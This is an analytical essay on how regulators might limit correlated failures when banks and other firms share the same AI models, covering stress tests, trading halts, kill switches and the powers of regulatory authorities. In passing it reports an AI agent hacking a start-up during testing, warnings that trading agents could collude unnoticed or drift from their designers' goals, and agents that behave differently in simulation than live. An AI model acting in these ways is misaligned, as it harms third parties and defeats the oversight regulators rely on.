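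A regulator can check whether agents behave the same way outside a simulation by having the firm run them on live news and prices without executing their orders. If an agent trades cautiously in the simulation but boldly on live data, the regulator should not trust the simulation. Unexecuted orders do not move prices, so this check can show whether agents would all start selling but not what they would do once their selling pushed prices down.

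People are unreliable in exercises too. The British results were based on what firms said they would do, and a fund manager who promises to buy during a panic may lose his nerve. With an AI agent, the regulator can run the actual system instead of asking its owner to predict what it would do. That may make AI agents easier to test than people, provided the firm supplies the same version and instructions it actually uses.

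### When banks copy the supervisor's model

A stress test can also make firms more alike. The Federal Reserve now estimates banks' losses with its own models, and for years it did not publish them in full. Banks complained that they were being judged by a "black box". Bernanke accepted that banks should understand in general terms how the models worked. But he worried that if the Federal Reserve disclosed more, banks would stop maintaining independent models and adopt its models to pass the test more easily. Every model has blind spots, so the result could be a "model monoculture" vulnerable to a single, common failure.

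Banks could also move their money into whatever the published model treats as safest, so the test could help create the shared weakness it was supposed to find.

The Federal Reserve has since moved towards disclosure. Business groups sued it, claiming that its secrecy broke the law on how US agencies make rules. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 in October 2025 to propose more openness, and Michael Barr, its former head of supervision, cast the vote against. The Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comments on the models and on a formal process for disclosing them in future.

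There are good reasons for greater openness. A bank that must hold billions of dollars more in capital because of a model should be able to challenge it, and outside experts may find errors that the Federal Reserve's own reviewers missed. Bernanke's fear is also hard to test. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* notes that openness need not make banks complacent, but that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has. Since reforms in 2019, only the eight US banks most important to the global financial system have had to run their own version of the test every year. Most others with less than $250 billion in assets no longer have to run one, which leaves fewer independent results to compare with the official ones.

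Stress tests could lead banks to adopt the same AI fallback. Suppose 45 banks are tested on how they cope when their main model fails, and those that use model B as their fallback do best. A year later, most of the others have switched to model B. More banks now pass the test, but a fault in model B or a capacity shortage at its provider would leave nearly all of them without a fallback.

A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing the result it wants, such as processing 80% of payments within four hours, without recommending a model that achieves it. It should also simulate the failure of the most popular fallback in the following year's test. If it uses AI to write scenarios or judge firms' answers, it should not use the same base model as most of the firms, because it would then share their blind spots.

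## Limiting the damage when many systems fail at once

Firms will probably keep choosing the same few leading models, so regulators also need ways to limit the damage when those models fail. Breeden (2026) gave the fullest official account of the options in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an AI agent does, which means relying more on automatic safeguards.

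Breeden raised most of the measures below as questions rather than proposals. Staggered updates are a common precaution in the software industry. The table gives one plausible trigger and decision-maker for each measure.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Prices fall by a set percentage | The exchange, under rules fixed in advance | People have time to check a rumour and find buyers | Investors may sell early to avoid getting stuck |
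| Stop switch | Evidence that a model is faulty | Whoever controls access to it, possibly on a regulator's order | The bad decisions stop | Every user loses the model at once |
| Staggered updates | A new version or security patch | The provider, or deployers that can postpone it | A faulty update reaches few firms | Firms that wait keep the old flaws |
| Separate fallback | The main model stops or goes wrong | Each firm | Essential work continues | Higher costs and often worse decisions |
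| Takeover of basic functions | A bank cannot serve its customers | The central bank, or banks under a prior agreement | People can still pay and withdraw cash | Healthy banks get extra work, and more copies of customers' records exist |
| Stability in agents' goals | Prices fall sharply | The firm that designs the agent, under a regulator's rule | Agents sell less into a falling market | Clients may lose money to protect others |

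### Trading halts

A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during the day normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. *Critical Market Crashes* (2003) gives the usual argument for the pause, which is that brokers can use it to contact clients and collect money from them, while investors get over their panic. If AI agents are selling because of a false story, people can also use the time to correct it.

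But an expected halt can speed up selling, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund must raise cash today. It won't be able to sell if trading halts, so it sells now, even if it thinks the price is too low. Its sale brings the halt closer and gives other investors the same reason to hurry.

In January 2016, China's regulators introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the rule's first four days, both times within minutes of reopening after a 15-minute halt, and the regulators suspended the rule. The two thresholds were probably too close together. In the US, the second halt comes at a 13% fall.

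Other evidence is harder to interpret. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that on crash days, offers to buy disappeared as shares approached their daily price limit, while offers to sell surged. Frightened investors might have behaved the same way without a limit. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest losses, but these countries may have differed in other ways. AI agents could worsen a rush to sell before a limit is reached, because they can all track how close prices are to it and sell within seconds.

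Exchanges can instead let trading continue but reject orders outside a set price range. In a simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), this stopped falls about as well as a trading halt when both had matching settings. However, the permitted prices can become out of date. Clancy (2026), in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*, reports that participants at a roundtable objected to proposed price limits for round-the-clock US trading for this reason.

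At the same Sintra forum as Breeden, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund noted that AI makes it quicker to write, test and launch trading strategies, so fast automated trading could spread to assets that change hands less often (Adrian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). He cautioned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private markets and where trading is fragmented. A halt works best when everyone sees the same price and trades in the same place. Dealers trade many company bonds privately, so there is no single exchange to close, and stopping one trading venue may just move the sales to another.

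### Preventing everyone from selling at once

A less drastic approach is to slow down or vary the rules that make AI systems sell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested this in a simulated market where AI agents manage people's savings. The market has 20 large US shares, with returns drawn from real data for 1990–2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market's value. Each agent assesses the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades.

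The risk checks are simple automatic rules. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, much as banks with VaR limits do, and 30% of agents halve a client's holdings once their value has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This extreme loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The AI agents' extreme loss was 1.82 times (give or take 0.79) that of an older type of automated adviser, which was given the same views about shares but reviews each client only once a month.

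The paper also derives a *liquidation multiplier*, which shows how much forced selling enlarges an initial fall:

Total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

κ = παε × λ/D

Here α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the proportion of their money that follows an automatic selling rule, ε is the amount they sell for a given price fall, and λ/D measures how far each sale moves the price. If κ is 0.5 when agents manage 10% of the market, a 2% fall grows to 4%. At 16%, κ is 0.8 and the same fall grows to 10%. At 20%, κ reaches 1 and, in theory, the selling never ends.

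The full simulation did not come close to that point under its normal assumptions. In the main version, selling four times as much doubles the effect on the price, so each round of selling is weaker than the last. Even when Kohli made the price effect proportional, applied automatic rules to every agent and gave agents 20% of the market, the estimated κ was only 0.06. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time rather than from a long chain reaction.

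Kohli then compared ways to reduce the extreme loss.

| Change | Effect on the extreme loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | None (±5%) |
| Views tailored much more to each client | +6% (±3) |
| A lot of random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping agents' trades when their total gets too large | −35% (±4) |
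| Giving agents different risk limits and ways of measuring risk | −52% (±6) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (±4) |

The measures that worked all changed the automation. Making agents' opinions more varied did not help, because an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another. Similar opinions therefore crowd money into the same shares but rarely make agents sell the whole market, whereas the automatic risk rules do.

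The cap alone restricted trading on 14.6% of days, which is far too often for an emergency measure, but adding the other two changes reduced this to 0.7%. Varied settings worked best for selling rules that respond to volatility, while slower trading worked best for those that respond to losses.

Having more providers reduced the damage when only one of them failed. Kohli gave agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when the information reached only the dominant provider, which served about 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the information, the number of providers made almost no difference to the fall in prices, but the three automation changes together nearly halved it, from 1.22% to 0.64%.

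### What depends on the assumptions

The estimated 63% reduction is more reliable than the estimated size of the extreme loss. Kohli repeated the test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the combined measures cut the loss by 59–70% each time. But the loss without the measures ranged from 0.93% to 3.09%, depending mainly on how strongly sales move prices. In a harsher test, where buyers retreated further in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the measures and none did with them. The measures had no clear effect on clients' risk-adjusted returns.

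Replays of past crises also gave mixed results. In the model, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced this effect to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In the 2008 replay, however, agents made the crash slightly shallower because they sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom.

Several important inputs are assumptions, including the agents' share of the market and how many of them use automatic selling rules. The model leaves out bonds and rarely traded assets, whose prices can move much more when they are sold. It also leaves out investors who buy cheap shares from the agents or sell ahead of them.

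The simulated agents follow formulas and are not language models. Kohli based the similarity of different providers' views on the risk floor that Ross and colleagues measured, but the agents' risk rules do not depend on the provider, so switching providers cannot change when those rules make an agent sell. Using different models might help more if real language models decide for themselves when to cut risk. The study gives good reason to regulate automatic selling rules, but it is weak evidence that model diversity is useless.

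### Measuring correlation without sharing clients' trades

To know whether agents are trading together, a regulator needs data from many competing platforms, which cannot simply share their clients' trades. Kohli proves that it needs only a total. Each platform divides each client's daily net trade by that client's typical trade size, then adds up the results. If S is the total for all N clients, the effective number of independent investors is:

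N² / average of S²

If 1,000 clients trade independently, S² averages 1,000, so they count as 1,000 investors. If they all trade identically, S² is 1,000,000 and they count as one. If S² averages 500,000, they count as two.

The platforms can combine their figures with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals the total but not what each platform contributed. They also add a little random noise so that nobody can work out one client's trades from the total. With 100,000 clients and strict privacy, the noise changed the simulated estimate by a median of only 0.2%. It had a larger effect when the noisy data was used to trigger the cap on trading. Trading was then restricted on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients, though this problem disappeared with ten million.

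However, correlation was a poor warning sign. Kohli tried to predict extreme losses in 80 simulated markets using data from 160 others. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the variation in those losses. An index that combined the swings in agents' total trades, market volatility and the effect of sales on prices explained 56%. The index might do worse in real markets, since the same model produced all 240 simulated ones. Still, a regulator could collect data on total trades in the same private way, and these data look more useful than the correlation.

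### Adding market stability to agents' goals

Breeden asked whether trading agents' goals could include those of public policy. For example, a firm might train an agent to maximise its profit minus a penalty for selling into a falling market. If selling now would save a client £10 and the penalty is equivalent to £12, the agent waits.

The client may then lose the £10, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to act in the client's interest. Clients would also have a reason to switch to a competitor whose agent lacks the penalty, so the rule would have to apply to all firms. Even then, agents with the same penalty might hold back together and later sell together. Breeden also warned that agents' objectives can drift from what their designers intended.

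Regulators would have to make sure that agents do not learn to cooperate in harmful ways. Adrian warned that interacting agents could collude and that authorities might struggle to notice. For now, varying risk limits across agents is more practical, because every client keeps some protection against losses and a supervisor can check the limits without understanding an agent's goals.

### Switching off a faulty model

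A stop switch cuts off a model while the rest of the market keeps operating. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that different organisations control different switches. A provider can block a customer's access, a network operator can block certain addresses, and a data centre can disconnect anything from one chip to the whole building. Before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the problem comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to check that it worked.

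Much of the political interest in stop switches concerns AI that escapes human control. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. A bank's model that follows instructions but misjudges payments usually calls for a narrower switch. A provider's switch cannot stop an open-weight model that banks run on their own computers.

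The main hazard is that stopping a widely used model causes an outage for all its users at once, as the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models did. Suppose many banks use one model to screen ten million payments a day, and a fault lets through an extra £2 million of fraud a day. Without the model, the banks can check only three million payments a day, so seven million have to wait. If a day's delay costs more than about 29p per payment, stopping the model does more harm than the fault.

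The banks could avoid that choice by stopping the model only for larger payments. If payments above £1,000 make up 5% of the total but 80% of the extra fraud, the banks' fallbacks could check all 500,000 of them without creating a backlog, and the extra fraud would fall to £400,000 a day.

Trading agents are hard to stop safely, because a stopped agent may leave behind large investments and half-finished trades. If agents do much of the buying in a market, switching them all off could also cause the price collapse it was meant to prevent. Limiting how fast they can sell may be safer, unless the fault is so serious that any further trade is dangerous.

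Banks and exchanges must be able to identify faulty agents to stop them without stopping the rest. Business Quarter reports that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. The Bank also said in November that recent incidents showed how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. That difficulty is a good reason to put the switch that stops an agent outside the agent, for example in the payment system that carries out its instructions.

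### Updating in stages

A provider can release an update to a few customers first, watch for problems, and then release it to the rest. If five of 100 banks install a faulty version and the fault appears within a day, the other 95 can avoid it. This helps much less if the fault takes weeks to notice. Banks that reach a model over the internet can delay an update only if the provider keeps the old version available.

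The drawback is greatest for security patches. Breeden warned that attackers can study a patch to find the weakness it fixes and exploit that weakness at firms that haven't installed it. But a rushed patch can cause an outage.

Suppose 1% of patches disable every bank that installs them. If 100 banks install each patch immediately, each patch will cause an average of one bank outage. If five banks go first and the rest wait a day, the average falls to 0.05, but attackers may hit some of the 95 that wait. If an attack does as much damage as an outage, waiting is better only when each unpatched bank has less than a 1% chance of being successfully attacked that day. Waiting makes more sense when a simultaneous outage would be especially harmful, and less when criminals are already exploiting the flaw. Regulators should therefore allow a faster schedule for urgent patches, but still have a few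 banks test them for some hours first.

### Keeping basic services running

Breeden asked whether the most important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty computers. Rebuilding is slower but may be the only safe option if an attacker has also tampered with the backup. Rebuilding requires a clean copy of the firm's data and software.

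A fallback that relies on fixed rules or trained staff may stop working well if the bank never uses it. To check that it works, the bank could send 5% of its payments through the fallback every day, but this could delay more honest payments. If the bank handles a million payments a day and the fallback wrongly holds 3% of honest payments instead of the model's 1%, it will wrongly hold about 1,000 extra payments each day. That may be acceptable if staff can release them quickly.

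If a bank's own fallback fails, another bank could take over its basic functions. Breeden cited Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022, in which banks keep a shared network of branches open during power cuts. A similar arrangement for AI failures might let people withdraw cash, receive wages and make essential payments through a different bank. That bank would need a recent record of each customer's balance, and the banks would have to agree in advance who pays if the record is wrong.

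Banks can take over each other's work much more easily when few of them fail. If ten of 100 equal banks stop and the others take over all their work, each remaining bank has 11% more to do. If 45 stop, each has 82% more. Limiting the takeover to basic functions that make up a fifth of the work would reduce the 82% increase to 16%. The banks that take over must also use different models from those that failed, or they may fail too.

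## Deciding which authority can act

Many of these measures work only if somebody can give orders to many organisations. A bank can arrange its own fallback, but it can't make its competitors choose a different one, and banks that agreed among themselves which model each would use might break competition law. The orders would therefore have to come from public authorities, each of which sees only part of the problem.

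Suppose 60 banks and 300 employers use the same model. The banking supervisor can question the banks but not the employers. An AI regulator can examine the model but may not know which decisions depend on it. A competition authority can find out how large the provider is, but has little reason to object if the provider won its customers fairly.

The table shows which authorities could order a count of a model's users, impose a diversity requirement, or order a test in which many users face the same failure. Some entries are uncertain because no authority has yet tried to use its powers this way.

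| Authority | Count of users | Diversity requirement | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisors | Yes, among the firms they supervise | Perhaps, for those firms | Yes, for those firms |
| Overseers of critical suppliers | Yes, for a designated supplier's financial customers | No | Yes, with designated suppliers |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | A total, from the provider | No | Of several models, but not of their deployers |
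| Competition authorities | Yes, during a market inquiry | Only indirectly, such as by blocking a merger | No |
| Equality and labour regulators | Usually one employer at a time | No | No |

Competition authorities have strong powers to collect information. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to answer questions about AI investments and partnerships. But competition law is about market power. If ten providers each have 10% of a market, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration is only 1,000, so the market looks competitive even if all ten models reject the same applicants.

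### What financial supervisors could order

Financial supervisors have the broadest powers over deployers. The main objective of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, is the safety and soundness of individual firms. Parliament defined that objective to include avoiding harm to the stability of the financial system, so the PRA could probably justify making large banks keep a second model supplier for payments. A cap on one model's share would be harder to defend, because the PRA would have to refuse to let a bank use a model that was safe for that bank.

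EU supervisors would have difficulty raising capital requirements for banks that use similar models. They can raise a bank's requirement to cover its own risks, but a 2019 reform stopped them from using these individual additions to address risks to the financial system. An authority would have to use a macroprudential instrument instead, such as the systemic risk buffer that EU countries can impose on groups of banks, but this buffer was not designed to vary with how similar banks' models are.

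The bodies that monitor the whole financial system have less power to compel anyone. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations, but recipients may decline to act if they explain why. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can give binding directions only on a specified set of tools, such as limits on mortgage lending, and otherwise makes recommendations.

These bodies also do not always concentrate on correlation. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) describes reports that the Board and the Bank each published on 7 July. Their warnings about advanced AI mainly concerned cyber-attacks. The Board also warned about the EU's dependence on foreign AI companies. That dependence affects enforcement too, because a European supervisor cannot order an American provider to restore a model that the US government has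 told it to withdraw.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

Supervisors used to oversee technology companies mainly through the banks that hired them. The EU and the UK now also oversee some suppliers directly. A *critical third party* is a supplier that financial regulators may oversee because many firms depend on it.

The three European financial supervisory authorities published the EU's first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. The list has 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups into large cloud providers, data centres, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (M and Young,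 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services among them.

DORA has four criteria for choosing them:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important its financial customers are
- how heavily they rely on it for critical work
- how hard it would be to replace

All four criteria concern a service that stops or breaks down. A supplier whose product leads a hundred banks to make the same bad decisions could meet them, but only because the banks depend on it. The overseers would have no particular reason to look at the decisions.

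The EU overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes, including changes to prevent a single point of failure. A supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. A supplier may decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier that leaves a serious risk unaddressed, but they cannot use this power to limit how many banks rely on a safe supplier.

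The UK was slower. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody until the Treasury designated a supplier, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

Three of these four companies are incorporated in Ireland or Luxembourg, so British regulators need help from abroad. The regulators signed a cooperation agreement with their EU counterparts in January 2026.

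The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the four suppliers and can make and enforce rules for them. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the suppliers must identify and manage risks to the services that the financial system depends on, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can also ask a supplier to arrange a review that collects information from inside the company, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

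The FCA describes the aim, which is macroprudential, as addressing risks to the whole system where many firms rely on the same services. A few years ago, no British regulator had direct powers over these suppliers to pursue that aim. But the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* presents all four suppliers as cloud and technology providers, and the stated purpose is to keep their services running.

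### Has anyone designated an AI provider?

Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, and no company on either list was designated for its AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are on both lists and sell AI models through their cloud services, so some AI models are covered indirectly. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the overseers can ask Amazon how it would keep that service running, provided they treat it as one of the services the financial system depends on. They have no such power over Anthropic if the bank buys the same model from it directly.

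The law would allow the UK to close this gap. It sets no limit on the number of designations, and a supplier can qualify if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Treasury decides, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take about six months. That is tolerable for cloud computing, where customers switch providers slowly. Banks can switch AI models much faster, so many of a provider's customers might already be leaving for another by the time the regulators finish its case.

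Designation would also miss two of the links described earlier. If savers let an AI assistant move their deposits, its provider serves the savers, not the banks, so the British regime doesn't cover that service. When a hundred banks run the same open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no supplier to designate.

### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", but its definition starts with a model's capabilities rather than with correlated failure. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread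 widely through the products built on the models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations, and one of its criteria is the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This count is a poor guide to financial dependence, because a model that helps 10,000 shops write advertisements meets the threshold, while one that screens payments for a country's six largest banks falls far below it.

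The Act's reach depends on the kind of correlated failure, and it fits best when one advanced model fails in many products at once. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models create, and the Act's preamble gives disruption of critical sectors as an example of such a risk. But a provider could still argue that an ordinary outage has nothing to do with a model's advanced capabilities.

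The Act fits much less well when different companies' models make the same mistakes. Suppose two providers' models each miss 2% of fraudulent payments, and 1% get past both. That is 25 times the 0.04% that would get past both if the models' errors were independent. Each provider can truthfully report an error rate of 2%, and neither can calculate the overlap without the other's answers. The excess risk comes from the combination of the two models, for which neither provider is responsible.

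A lawyer could still argue that correlated failure is specific to advanced capabilities, because Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more capable models tend to share more mistakes. But that reading would give a provider a duty it could hardly carry out, since it can't see competitors' models before their release.

The code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, doesn't settle the question. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a conscientious provider could include the effects of many deployers relying on its model. But the four listed risks give a provider no reason to compare its model's errors with those of a competitor's model.

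Narrow models, such as those that only score loan applicants, fall outside these rules. Funcas' *La IA entra en la agenda de la estabilidad financiera* (2026) notes that the Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, including certain financial uses. These cover credit scoring and the selection of job applicants, but they too apply to one system at a time. Providers have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but private deployers don't have to register their use of them, so the database won't show how many lenders share a model.

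### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers could support two of the three orders. The Commission can ask a provider how many business users it has, because the number matters for designating a model. It could also evaluate several advanced models on the same cases and count their shared errors, although it would need a legal ground for evaluating each one. It would then know more about correlation than any single provider does. But it would not know which of those errors matter to a bank, and it could not order the bank to use a different model.

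Restricting a popular model could cause an outage for everyone who relies on it. Before ordering a restriction, officials would need to find out from financial supervisors how many banks have a working fallback, and perhaps give those banks time to move their payments to it.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board came closer to describing the problem in its draft guidance for financial firms of all kinds, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published for consultation on 10 June 2026. The guidance warns that common models, datasets or infrastructure can lead to correlated behaviour across firms, which can amplify herding and worsen cash shortages in a crisis.

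The final report followed on 15 October, with 12 voluntary practices. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Board had added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The first four practices cover firm-wide strategy, accountability, risk management and ability to adapt. The other eight cover individual uses of AI, including risk assessment, choice of technology, human oversight, security and suppliers.

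None of the 12 is about correlated behaviour. Under the sixth, a firm should choose models that suit its business needs and the risks of the task, but a bank can do that and still pick the same model as everyone else. The twelfth mentions concentration, but under the consultation text each firm monitors only its own exposure and plans its own exit, perhaps to another AI provider. This does not stop banks from all choosing the same provider.

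The most relevant suggestion is that firms "explore" joint scenario tests and sector exercises with AI providers. A single bank can't organise such a test, and a provider that no authority has designated can decline to take part. The Board notes that once authorities have designated a supplier, their oversight can include joint exercises with financial firms. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to designate a widely used AI provider, even if its service has never failed.

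EthicAI, which sells independent assurance of AI systems, praised the Board for treating correlated behaviour and supplier concentration together. The Board's account of the risks deserves that praise, but the practices it sets out for individual firms are weaker, because no firm can see or control the correlation.

### The bills before the US Congress

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. That authority doesn't help with a model that employers or hospitals share.

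Three major proposals for regulating advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. As Transformer describes them, all three target developers and the dangers of their models. None of the main provisions would count the organisations that depend on a model, require them to use different models or test them together.

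Some of the powers could still help. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could give every new model the same questions and compare its mistakes with those of earlier models. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like the European proposal to make providers bear some of the losses, this would give developers a reason to care how widely their models are used. Liability would do little to make competing developers' models less alike, because each developer would pay only for its own model's share of the harm.

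### Three ways to divide the work

One option is to **extend the powers of each sector's regulator**. The Treasury Committee favoured a step in this direction for British finance in its January 2026 report, which recommended that the Treasury use its powers to designate critical third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). This option is practical because a banking supervisor knows which payments are urgent, already has the banks' data and can give them binding orders.

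Sector supervisors can miss a model that is important to the whole economy but doesn't dominate any one sector. Suppose each supervisor investigates a model once it makes 30% of the important decisions in its sector. A model that makes 25% of them in each of banking, insurance, hospitals, electricity and recruitment would never trigger an inquiry, although one fault could disrupt all five at once. Recruitment also has no equivalent of a banking supervisor, so there may be no existing powers to extend.

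A second option is **a body that covers every sector**. The sponsors of the US bills want a single regulator for advanced models, though mainly because of other dangers. For correlated failure, a single body would let providers report their customers to one authority instead of five. It would also bring scarce experts together and could test the same model for use by both banks and employers. But it would know less about any particular industry, and a single set of official tests could give every sector the same blind spot. Its orders might also conflict with a supervisor's. For example, it might tell banks to stop using a model while the banking supervisor told them to keep payments moving, and someone would have to decide which order took priority.

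The third option is to **keep technology-neutral rules as they stand**, so that a bank has to keep payments running whatever caused the interruption. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks and other financial firms, supported an outcomes-based and technology-neutral approach in its response to the Financial Stability Board and did not propose additional requirements. Its members would bear the cost of any new requirements, but the position is reasonable because rules that name a technology go out of date quickly, and a firm with one simple chatbot shouldn't need a separate compliance department for it. The Bank of England took a similar position when it told Parliament it would add AI to its existing stress tests.

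Neutral rules suit outages much better than shared errors, because no existing rule makes anyone compare one bank's wrongful rejections with another's.

It therefore seems best to leave powers over deployers with their existing supervisors and add a small cross-sector unit. Supervisors would run joint tests and, if necessary, order changes, because they can judge what those orders would disrupt. The unit would collect customer numbers from providers and measure shared errors, but it could not tell a bank or an employer which model to use. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office could start with general-purpose models, since the Commission already has the power to evaluate them. Supervisors would have to supply realistic cases, and lawmakers would probably have to let supervisors and the Office exchange confidential data.

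Equality regulators need an additional power to oversee hiring software. A regulator that investigates one employer can discover that the employer's software is biased, but not that 155 other employers use the same software to screen applicants. The simplest remedy would be to let the regulator demand a customer list from the vendor.
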